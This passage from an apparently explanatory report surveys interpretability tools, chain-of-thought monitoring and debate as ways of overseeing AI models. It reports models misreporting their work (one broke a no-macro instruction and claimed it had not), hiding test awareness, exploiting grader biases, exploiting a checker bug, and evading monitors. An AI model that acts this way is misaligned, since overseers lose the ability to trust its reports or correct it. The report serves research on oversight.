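| C | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0, 0, 1 |
| A and B | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | 0 | 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The network recovers a feature perfectly when it is active alone. Two features at once come out at half strength, and all three cancel out. The arrangement therefore works well only if features rarely occur together. If each feature is active 1 per cent of the time, independently of the others, then when one is active, at least one of the other two is also active only about 2 per cent of the time. If each is active half the time, that figure is 75 per cent. Elhage and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a network with five features and two units. It kept only the two most important features if all five were common, but stored more of them if they were rare.

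Unit 1 responds to all three features, so a value of 0.5 there could, on its own, mean that A is present at half strength or that A and B are both present. Large models have thousands of units in each layer, so they have room for a vast number of nearly perpendicular directions, and nobody knows in advance which ones the model uses.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that searches for those directions. The best-known early use on a large model is Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, a study of Claude 3 Sonnet, which was then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The method has five steps:

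1. Run the model on a lot of text and record the activations *x* at its middle layer.
2. Use an encoder to turn each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, *f*, one for each candidate feature. The longest list had about 34 million entries.
3. Use a decoder to rebuild the activations by adding up one direction *d* for each feature, multiplied by its number in the list.
4. Train the encoder and decoder to make the total of ‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*ᵢ‖*d*ᵢ‖ as small as possible, where *x̂* is the rebuilt version.
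5. Look at the passages in which a feature is most active, and give it a label.

The second term in step 4 penalizes the autoencoder for using many features at once, which forces it to represent each piece of text with a small number of them. On average, fewer than 300 of the 34 million features were active at a time.

One feature responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and to pictures of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Others responded to coding errors, sarcasm and deception. Turning up a feature changed the model's output in a way that fitted the feature's label, which is good evidence that the model used that feature. But Templeton and colleagues warned that a feature for deception could be active when a model was merely writing about lies.

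The autoencoders accounted for at least 65 per cent of the variation in the activations. Making them bigger brought diminishing gains, since about 65 per cent of the features in the largest one never became active in a test on ten million pieces of text, leaving about 12 million working features. The researchers thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the model's features, and that a complete search with the same method would take more computing power than training the model had.

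Even the 65 per cent figure may overstate how well the method works. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four leading designs found only 7 to 9 per cent of these features but still explained about 71 per cent of the variation, so an autoencoder can evidently reconstruct activations fairly well from the wrong features.

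### Google DeepMind changes direction

Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of request the detector had not seen before. The team compared them with linear probes, which are much simpler. To make a probe, researchers collect labelled examples of harmful and harmless requests and find the single direction in the model's activations that best separates them. In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported that the autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute. As a result, the team gave basic research on autoencoders a lower priority. Google's later work on probes for its Gemini models fits this change.

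*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in other tasks, such as spotting poor-quality data. Autoencoders looked promising until the researchers tried simpler methods, which did about as well.

These results are a strong argument against using autoencoders to detect something already well defined. They matter less for exploration, because a probe can find only what researchers have thought to look for and collected examples of. Anthropic has kept working on autoencoders, and its *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 describes a version that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

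### Tracing a rhyme

A list of active features does not explain how a model gets from a question to an answer. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) addressed this with a replacement model, which is a partial copy of the original model. The replacement model uses sparse features in place of the components that process each position in the text separately. It leaves attention, the components that move information between positions, unchanged.

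For a given prompt, the researchers calculate how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the next word. They draw the result as a graph and remove the least influential parts. Removing about nine tenths of the features typically reduces how much the graph explains by about a fifth. The graph is only a hypothesis, so they test it by suppressing or boosting features in the original model.

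*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one experiment, the model was given a first line ending in "grab it" and completed the couplet with a line ending in "rabbit". The graph suggested that the model had considered possible rhymes in advance rather than improvising until it needed one, even though it produces one word at a time. Features for the sound at the end of the first line activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the second line had begun. The "rabbit" features then influenced the last word and some of the words before it, such as "like", which set up a comparison with a rabbit.

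When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line ending in "habit". They also inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended the next line with that word 70 per cent of the time. This is convincing evidence of planning in those poems, but the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the model doesn't always plan or because their tool lacked the right features.

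### How often tracing fails

Circuit tracing gave Lindsey and colleagues satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They published the successful cases, and even in those the method explained only a small fraction of what the model was doing. This falls far short of the standard Yudkowsky and Soares use, which is how well IBM's engineers understood Deep Blue.

The replacement models are also rough copies. The best one for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original in 50 per cent of tests, which somewhat understates the overall match because the tests left out the easiest words. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the features failed to account for about 22 per cent of what they were meant to reproduce. Ameisen and colleagues add the missing part back as an "error" that nobody can interpret.

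Error sometimes makes up nearly the whole graph. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capitals, the model refused, but the researchers couldn't trace why because almost everything active on the disguised words was error. This is a serious weakness for oversight, since people who want to misuse a model have good reason to write strange prompts.

Other failures occur because the graph does not explain attention. In one example, the model was asked to choose the year the Second World War ended and correctly answered "B". The graph linked this answer to a feature marking the text after that letter, but did not show how the model identified 1945 as the right year.

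A replacement model can also reach the right answer through different steps from the original model. When the researchers changed a feature in both, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. Open models, whose weights anyone can download, allow finer checks. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen report that several groups have rebuilt the method for small open models, so outsiders can test it without access to Anthropic's models.

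### Putting activations into words

Newer tools use one language model to describe another's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models, called oracles, that take a set of activations and a question about them and answer in ordinary language. In one test, the oracle had to find a secret word that developers had trained a model to keep out of its answers. Oracles matched or beat earlier methods of reading activations on all four of the paper's main tasks.

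An oracle doesn't indicate how confident it is in an answer. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared five ways to estimate this confidence on the secret-word task. If an auditor can list the possible answers, the best way is to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the auditor can sample twenty answers and measure how often they agree, which needs only five known secret words for tuning. Agreement helps separate guesses from stable answers, but an oracle with a consistent bias could give the same wrong answer all twenty times.

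The question can also suggest an answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method from Anthropic that avoids this by asking no question. The method starts with two copies of the model under study. One, the verbaliser, receives an activation vector (the full set of activations at one point in the text) and writes a short description of it. The other, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt vector is close to the original.

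This reward does not require the description to be true, or even readable. In early experiments, some descriptions became garbled while the reconstruction improved, so the researchers began by training both copies on ordinary summaries. After that, the reconstruction explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variation in the activations, rising to 60 to 80 per cent by the end of training. Shuffling the descriptions, paraphrasing them or translating them into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse, so the descriptions were apparently not written in a private code. The researchers think that much longer training probably would produce one.

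Editing a description can change what the model does. In the rhyme experiment, this time with Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers changed the references to rabbits into references to mice, rebuilt the vector and added the difference to the model's activations. The new rhyme appeared about half the time.

### Reading models before their release

Anthropic used these descriptions in its pre-release assessments of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model wrote any, as if the model had inferred from slight cues that the user spoke Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

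Mythos Preview was told not to use a macro (a shortcut in code) but used one and added a line to its program stating that it had not. The descriptions of its internal workings referred to misleading a grader, which the model never mentioned in its output.

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better in it than in real use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined Opus 4.6 on 16 evaluations. In ten of them, the descriptions indicated that the model recognised the test in more than 5 per cent of transcripts, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it did. By comparison, the method flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

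Nobody can check what the model really believed, but the measure changed as expected when the researchers changed the conditions. Making the tests more realistic lowered it or left it the same. The measure is more useful for comparing tests than for ruling out awareness in a model, though. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the descriptions showed less awareness than the model's own text, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 points in each long response.

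### False descriptions

A substantial share of the statements in the descriptions are false, and that share stayed about the same throughout training even as the descriptions became more informative. For example, a description of a passage on Korean history might name a chronicle that does not appear in the passage. Statements about the general theme are more reliable than statements about details, and a statement is more likely to be true if it recurs in the descriptions for several nearby words.

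These patterns come from statements about the input text, which anyone can check. Statements about the model's reasoning matter most to an overseer, but they can't be checked in the same way. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* avoids calling even a plausible description "true", because nobody has a correct account of the computation to compare it with.

A verbaliser may also supply information of its own. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that some explanations reflect processing in the verbaliser instead of in the model it is describing. This doubt applies to Anthropic's most impressive test, in which an AI auditor with access to a verbaliser could find the cause of a model's strange behaviour without seeing the training data. Researchers had trained the model, a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku, on invented documents about biases in the systems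 that score AI outputs, then trained it to exploit those biases and hide that it was doing so. Sparse autoencoders revealed particular habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not their cause, and did not help the auditor.

The verbaliser, however, started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights contained traces of the invented documents. This matters little to an auditor who only wants to find the secret, but more to one who wants to learn what the model was computing at a given moment. The choice of layer also mattered, because the output of verbalisers trained on a later layer did not mention the scoring systems. Auditors of a new model would not know in advance which layer to read.

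### Asking the model

A model can also describe its own workings, but its account may be wrong. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Tracing showed instead that some features computed an approximate answer, near 92, while others computed the last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. The model had probably learned the textbook explanation from text, while training had produced its actual method separately. A chain of thought can likewise misdescribe how a model reached its answer.

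To measure errors in a model's self-reports, researchers need to know the right answer in advance. They can choose a concept, such as lightning, add its activation pattern to the model's internal activity, and ask whether the model notices an unusual thought. In 2025 Anthropic's Jack Lindsey found that Claude Opus 4.1, one of the two best performers, detected and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials at the most effective setting.

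A later Anthropic paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in most trials. But the researchers began the model's answer for it with a claim to have detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept, which is easier than noticing it.

The same paper helps explain why self-reports are limited. For each word in the model's vocabulary, the researchers found the direction in the activations that, averaged over a thousand prompts, most affects whether the model will produce that word now or later. The part of the activations built from a few of these directions, which they call the J-space, never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variation.

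This small part has a large effect on the model's answers. The researchers prompted the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then tried to swap that concept for another. When they swapped only the part inside the J-space, the new concept entered the model's top five answers in 59 per cent of trials. When they swapped only the remaining part, which held about 93 per cent of the variation, this happened in 5 per cent of trials.

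An honest model might therefore be unable to report most of its own processing. But a part that accounts for little of the variation can still be important. When the J-space, the part easiest to put into words, was suppressed, the model could still write fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning. If dangerous plans need complex reasoning, they may have to pass through the J-space. Nobody has shown that this would still be true of much more capable models, or of a model that training had rewarded for keeping its plans out of the J-space.

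### Must superhuman systems have alien concepts?

Tools for reading a model's internal workings would be of little use if superhuman ability depended on concepts that people could not learn. The best test so far comes from chess. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) extracted concepts from its network that seemed to go beyond human chess knowledge. Four top grandmasters then studied positions that illustrated these concepts, and all four got better at solving such positions.

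So a superhuman system can have new concepts that experts can learn, but the result doesn't show that experts could learn all of them. The researchers kept only concepts that another AI system could learn from examples, which probably excluded the most difficult ones. The study also tested only four people, and some of their improvement may have come from practice. Chess also has an advantage over most subjects, because a strong program can immediately check whether a strange move is good.

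A more general reason to expect familiar concepts is the "platonic representation hypothesis", which Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that capable models converge on similar representations. They argued that all models learn from the same underlying world, and that fewer representations work as a model has to handle more tasks. As evidence, they compared models trained on images with models trained on text. For each picture and its caption, they checked whether the two models placed the same other items nearby. Better language models agreed more with the image models.

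Some findings about individual models support the same conclusion. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues found many human chess concepts in AlphaZero, even though it was trained without human games. Lindsey and colleagues found that the same features often respond to a text and its translations, and that Claude 3.5 Haiku shares more features between languages than a smaller model does. The second result is weaker evidence, because English, French and Chinese texts all describe the world in human terms.

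There is also good evidence against a strong version of the hypothesis. The agreement Huh and colleagues measured reached only about 0.16 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, and they left open whether the gap was noise or a real difference. Fabian Gröger and colleagues argued in 2026 that widely used measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. After they corrected for this, agreement about which items are close neighbours remained, but the apparent convergence of the overall structure largely disappeared.

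A model can share people's concepts and still use different methods. Claude 3.5 Haiku and a schoolchild both have the concept of a sum, but they add in different ways. People could also understand every concept in a plan without being able to search all the options it was chosen from, which is the problem of cognitive uncontainability.

The claim that superhuman systems *must* have alien concepts is therefore unsupported, and AlphaZero is some evidence against it. It is still quite possible that some will. Language models are less likely to have them because they start from human text, but this advantage could weaken as developers rely more on reinforcement learning, which rewards success however the model achieves it.

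### Whether reading keeps up

Researchers now apply interpretability tools to new models sooner. Anthropic published its circuit-tracing study of Claude 3.5 Haiku five months after releasing the model, but it examined Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with the newer tools before release. It is harder to tell whether researchers also understand a larger share of each new model, because the figures for variation explained come from different models, layers and methods and can't be read as a trend.

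A developer could check whether people's ability to read models is keeping up by repeating the hidden-motive test on every new generation. One team would train a copy of the new model to have a secret aim, and a second team would try to find it. The second team would do this once with interpretability tools and once with only the model's text, on different secrets of similar difficulty. If the tools' advantage shrank from one generation to the next at the same cost, people's ability to read the models would be falling behind. Some of the secrets would have to be ones the model had developed through reinforcement learning, because a secret planted by training on documents has already been put into words.

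Another test would measure how well a model solves hard problems when some of its activations are replaced with versions rebuilt from written descriptions. If its scores barely fell, the descriptions would contain most of what it needed. If stronger models lost more of their ability than weaker ones in the same test, they would be relying increasingly on something the descriptions leave out. The cause could be alien concepts or just a poor method of translating activations into text and back. To find out which, researchers could extract concepts from the missing part and try to teach them to experts, as Schut and colleagues did, but with a control group and without first discarding the concepts that were hard to teach.

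## Whether people can oversee reasoning they cannot fully follow

People who can't read a model's activations can instead read the chain of thought it writes before it answers, or ignore the reasoning and check the result. Chains of thought helped investigators work out what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face, but measurements from 2026 suggest that these chains are becoming less informative. Checking results works extremely well in mathematics but much less well for plans that nobody can test beforehand.

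### Why hard problems may need written reasoning

An ordinary language model passes its input through a fixed stack of layers once for each piece of text it produces. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a model with 100 layers can do roughly 100 steps in a row before it has to write something. A problem with 1,000 steps that each depend on the last is too long for one pass, but the model can write down an intermediate result, use it as input to the next pass and continue. Long calculations therefore have to go through the text, where people can read them.

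This argument doesn't cover problems a model can solve in a single pass, and it doesn't guarantee that the words match the computation. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways they might differ. A model may settle on an answer first and then write a plausible justification. It may need the extra steps that writing provides but not the words. In 2024, for example, Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained small models to solve harder problems by writing a row of dots before the answer. Or a model may carry information in its exact choice or order of words, which an ordinary reader would miss.

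No single test detects all of these. Researchers can plant a hint and see whether the chain mentions it, alter part of the chain and see whether the answer changes, or reword the chain and see whether the model does worse.

### Hints that go unmentioned

In the best-known test of this kind, from 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate chain of thought should have mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1, both now far out of date, mentioned it in 25 and 39 per cent of such cases respectively.

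*Lie to Me* (2026) builds on this design. Its hints include the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, a fake answer key in the question's metadata and a claim about what the automatic grader will accept. For any one question, all the hints point to the same wrong answer, so they can be compared fairly. According to the paper, its more explicit wording may make models both follow and admit to the hints more often. Disclosure rates may therefore depend partly on how testers phrase the hints.

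*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a chain can be faithful without mentioning the hint. *Thought Branches* (2025) suggests that a hint could slightly bias many steps, none of them about the hint, and that the chain could record those steps correctly. This is a fair point about the meaning of "faithful", but it doesn't much help a supervisor, who would still want to know that a hint such as a professor's supposed opinion had determined the answer.

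*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) distinguishes whether a model's chain of thought matches its computation from what a monitor can learn by reading it. A chain could match the computation perfectly but be too compressed for anyone to follow. It could also omit part of the computation but still reveal that the model was about to delete a file.

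### Shorter chains in newer models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures how much a monitor can learn about Astra's behaviour. Astra performs a task, and the monitor, a second model, answers a question about what Astra did, such as whether a planted hint affected Astra's answer or whether Astra cheated on a coding task. The monitor sees only the chain of thought, only the actions and final output, or everything. Its score depends on both catching the behaviour when it happened and not reporting it when it didn't.

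Monitors that read only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most chain lengths. This was mainly because Astra's chains were shorter and more often empty or nearly empty, so they often lacked the evidence the monitors needed. Much, but not all, of the gap disappeared when OpenAI compared longer chains of equal length. In one set of health questions, a patient's opinion shifted Astra's answers while the chain contained what looked like an independent reason. However, Astra acknowledged the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did, so monitors that saw only the output did better on Astra in that test.

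More fundamentally, Astra can do far more without writing any reasoning. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the tasks a model can complete without a chain of thought may have become about ten times longer. The argument that models must write out their reasoning to solve hard problems still holds, but it now applies to fewer problems. The system card also reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and, when instructed to, can sometimes act without its monitors noticing.

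OpenAI released Astra anyway, because other tests found it more likely than Sol to respect security and safety limits. That is a reasonable argument about one model, but it means relying more on tests of behaviour, which are weaker evidence when a model can recognise a test.

Results from other companies are mixed. Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind finds its Gemini 4 Argon harder to monitor than earlier models, although its reasoning is still legible and informative. Anthropic's audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, but less in more powerful models. The companies use different tests, so nobody can rank them. Some reasoning is also becoming harder to read. When OpenAI published examples of its agents' reasoning in a report on misbehaviour, it printed a plain-language interpretation beside each one.

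Outsiders often can't read the full text of a model's reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), in May OpenAI showed its customers only summaries of its models' reasoning. Anthropic offered the full text for some models but by default left it out for its Fable and Mythos models. Companies have a reason to withhold this text, since competitors can train on it. Davies and Bearman propose giving approved evaluators access to it, along with details of each model's design.

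### Reasoning in activations

Developers could also train models to reason without writing text. When an ordinary model writes a word, it reduces a long list of activations to a single choice from its vocabulary. A method called Coconut skips that choice and feeds the activations back in as the next input. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) explains that training starts with written reasoning and gradually replaces parts of it with unwritten steps.

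A model that reasons in activations instead of written words can carry more information from one step to the next. Choosing one word from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits, while 4,000 activations stored in 16 bits each take up 64,000. A model won't use all of that space, but *The Weight of Silence* (2026) notes that a single set of activations could in principle represent several possible next steps at once, whereas a written chain has to pick one, which may later prove wrong. The drawback, as *Ulterior Motives* (2026) points out, is that these intermediate steps have no inherent meaning in words.

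A looped transformer is a less drastic change. It sends its activations through the same block of layers several times before it writes anything. If a block of 20 layers runs five times, the model gets 100 steps from it instead of 20. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model* (Kahn, 2026) reports that studies have found such models can match standard ones with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power.

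Astra reportedly uses this design in part of its network. Jakub Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers replied that the company had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra than about other companies taking the technique further. In November, Davies and Bearman wrote that OpenAI had not categorically confirmed the design, and that no leading model was known to use a full system of reasoning in activations.

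Every language model does some of its reasoning in activations, so the boundary is blurred. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, planned its rhymes there. The amount of reasoning a model can do before it has to write matters most, and this can increase without a change in architecture. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater control over its chain of thought, and Pachocki expects monitoring to get harder for other reasons. If he is right, banning looped transformers would remove one threat to readable reasoning, but monitoring would still get harder.

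### Checking an answer without following the reasoning

In July 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939, after work by Anthropic's model Fable. Anyone who can multiply fractions can check half of the counterexample.

The conjecture concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether a map can be undone close to a given point. According to the conjecture, if the determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the whole map can be undone. A counterexample must therefore have such a determinant but send two different points to the same place. The new map sends (*x*, *y*, *z*) to these three numbers:

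(1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)

*y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)

2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

The map sends (0, 0, −1/4) to (−1/4, 0, 0), as the reader can see by putting in the zeros. It also sends (1, −3/2, 13/2) there, because *xy* is −3/2, so the first coordinate is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two are zero. Since at least two points go to (−1/4, 0, 0), the map can't be undone there. The other half of the check is a longer but routine calculation showing that the determinant is always −2.

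Finding the map was much harder. Terence Tao explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that the determinant of such a map would normally have many varying terms, and that making them all vanish means satisfying about 1,300 equations. Three typical polynomials of this degree have only 360 adjustable coefficients, 120 each, so a blind search would almost certainly fail.

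Mathematicians have since found a more natural explanation of why the counterexample works. The map amounts to multiplying a linear expression by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic splits into three linear factors, and any of them can serve as the linear expression, so three different starting points give the same result. Tao still has no completely satisfying geometric explanation for one step. But the counterexample is certain, because checking it doesn't require knowing why the map works or how the model found it.

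### What a machine-checked proof leaves to people

Most results are harder to check than a counterexample. A proof may have thousands of steps, and a reader can miss a gap in any of them. Lean and similar programs accept a proof only if each step follows from stated axioms by fixed rules. A small core program does the final checking, so it doesn't matter whether the proof's author was careless, dishonest or incomprehensible. People can rely on the Fermat formalisation without reading its 13 million lines.

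The guarantee applies to the formal statement, which may not be the one people had in mind. For example, any statement about every number that is both greater than 2 and less than 2 is true, because there are no such numbers, and Lean would accept a proof of it. Real mistakes are subtler, such as a definition that leaves out a case. No program can confirm that the formal statement matches what people meant, so somebody who understands the subject has to read it and every definition it depends on. This is usually far less work than reading the proof.

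Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, did some of this work for the new map. They used Isabelle, a different proof checker, to prove that the entries in their formal version of the Jacobian were correct. Using a second checker also protects against bugs in the first, like the one that agents exploited at the simulated mathematics conference.

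### Learning what the model found

People sometimes want to understand a result as well as trust it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) shows that they can do so even when a model did the original work alone. One of the paper's problems, 3SUM, is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The usual method takes about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and a standard hypothesis was that no method could lower the exponent. A Claude model found a method that lowers it, and the exponent in the paper is 1.9992.

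An Anthropic employee had asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. It developed the algorithm instead, in a session that produced 16 million tokens (pieces of text) without human input. At about three quarters of a word per token, that is 12 million words. Reading them at the pace of an ordinary book would take about 21 working weeks.

Anthropic gave the algorithm to Alman and Vassilevska Williams in September 2026, and their paper appeared in October. They explain the central idea in a few sentences. Many problems, including 3SUM, can be reduced to computing a few chosen entries in a large table of products. The algorithm takes a 1982 method for computing the whole table and skips the operations used only for unwanted entries. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened the result, replaced one of the model's steps with a known one and worked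 out further consequences. An Anthropic model then checked the main theorems in Lean, but not the versions for arbitrary real numbers.

This is encouraging, but the circumstances were unusually favourable. Alman and Vassilevska Williams are leading experts on these problems and had already tried similar approaches with other formulas. The algorithm combined ideas published decades earlier. The two researchers also used Claude to help check details and write the paper. A result built on unfamiliar concepts might take much longer to understand, and two specialists could not work through every result if models produced hundreds a week.

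Even with formal checking, people still had to judge whether the definitions were right. A theorem about running time depends on what counts as one step. If the formal definition let a computer add numbers of unlimited length in a single step, a slow algorithm could look fast.

### Where no quick check exists

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) observe in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that AI has advanced more slowly in work such as creative writing and the design of experiments, where a program can't easily grade the result. For such work, developers have to train models on ratings from people or other models, and those ratings are expensive or unreliable.

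Open-ended plans are hard to check partly because a reviewer has to notice what is missing. Suppose a city asks an AI system for a plan to end homelessness. Officials can confirm that the budget adds up and that the law allows each step, but not that the plan anticipates how landlords will respond or that no better plan exists.

Long delays make this problem worse. If the plan's main effects take ten years to appear, the developer will have replaced the system many times before anyone can score its work. Early signs may be available, but a system trained on them could get better at producing them without improving the final outcome. Small trials and reversible steps help, as they do with human planners, but some decisions can't be tried on a small scale or undone.

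Some disagreements would remain even if everyone knew the consequences. A hospital plan might shorten waiting times for a million people in cities but close the only clinic in a remote valley. Even if a model calculated both effects correctly, people could reasonably disagree about whether to go ahead. A checker can test whether a plan respects the priorities people have stated, but it can't determine which priorities they should have.

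Reviewers who can't check a recommendation have to judge the argument for it, which is a weak safeguard if the argument comes from a single persuasive system. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports experiments in which AI models were about equally persuasive for true and false claims when people were unsure of the answer. False claims were less persuasive only to people who were already confident of the truth. Arguing for the truth also helped AI models less than it helped human persuaders.

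### Weaker judges and stronger debaters

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed debate as a way to make arguments more informative. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a judge who knows less than either. The researchers hoped that a false claim would be easier to expose than to defend, so the judge would only have to follow the exchange, not solve the problem.

Researchers usually compare debate with "consultancy", in which one system argues for one answer. Kenton and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, found that weak AI judges did slightly better with a consultant than with a debate when the consultant argued for the right answer, but much worse when it argued for a wrong one. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that human judges often went wrong because the consultant obscured the relevant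 evidence.

Some early successes of debate may have come from giving judges information they lacked. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues had debaters argue about a story the judges could not read. Human judges reached 88 per cent accuracy, compared with 60 per cent without help. Debaters could quote the story, so the result doesn't show that debate helps a judge who already has all the evidence but can't evaluate it.

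Elasky and colleagues tested that harder case. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual puzzle and argued for its answer. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker judge who could see the whole problem decided whether the answer was correct. The last column of the table shows how much debate improved the judge's score compared with consultancy. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers.

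| Debater and judge | Task | Problems solved alone (debater, judge) | Gain from debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74%, 65% | 14.0 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68%, 59% | 1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65%, 52% | −0.2 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63%, 13% | 14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61%, 29% | 15.7 points |

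The two smallest gains could easily be due to chance, and the first pair gained only 7.3 points with simpler instructions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the two pairs that gained nothing, the critic was no better than the judge, and judges mostly treated its objections as testimony instead of testing them. With only five pairs, this explanation is still a hypothesis. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds added no measurable benefit.

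Debate may help people too. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), it raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent, though they were still wrong more than two times in five. The paper reports that the benefit carried over to related topics, but the rise there, from 50.6 to 58.4 per cent, was not statistically significant. It also found that weaker AI judges don't improve, which conflicts with three of the five pairs in the table. The tasks may explain the difference, since a judge can test a claimed error in a program more easily than most claims about the world.

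These methods may also weaken as the gap in ability grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels and colleagues (2025) modelled how often weaker systems could oversee stronger ones in four games. With a gap of 400 points on a chess-style rating scale, they estimated a success rate of 51.7 per cent for debate and between 9.4 and 13.5 per cent for the other three games, one of which involved finding deliberate flaws in code. The rates fell further when the systems being overseen were stronger still.

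Elasky and colleagues suggest testing each pair of models before relying on it, to find out whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. That test needs problems with known answers. For open-ended plans, developers could use past decisions with known outcomes, such as old public health programmes, as long as the models had not read about the outcomes in training. This would not work for judgements of value, because no later event shows which judgement was right.
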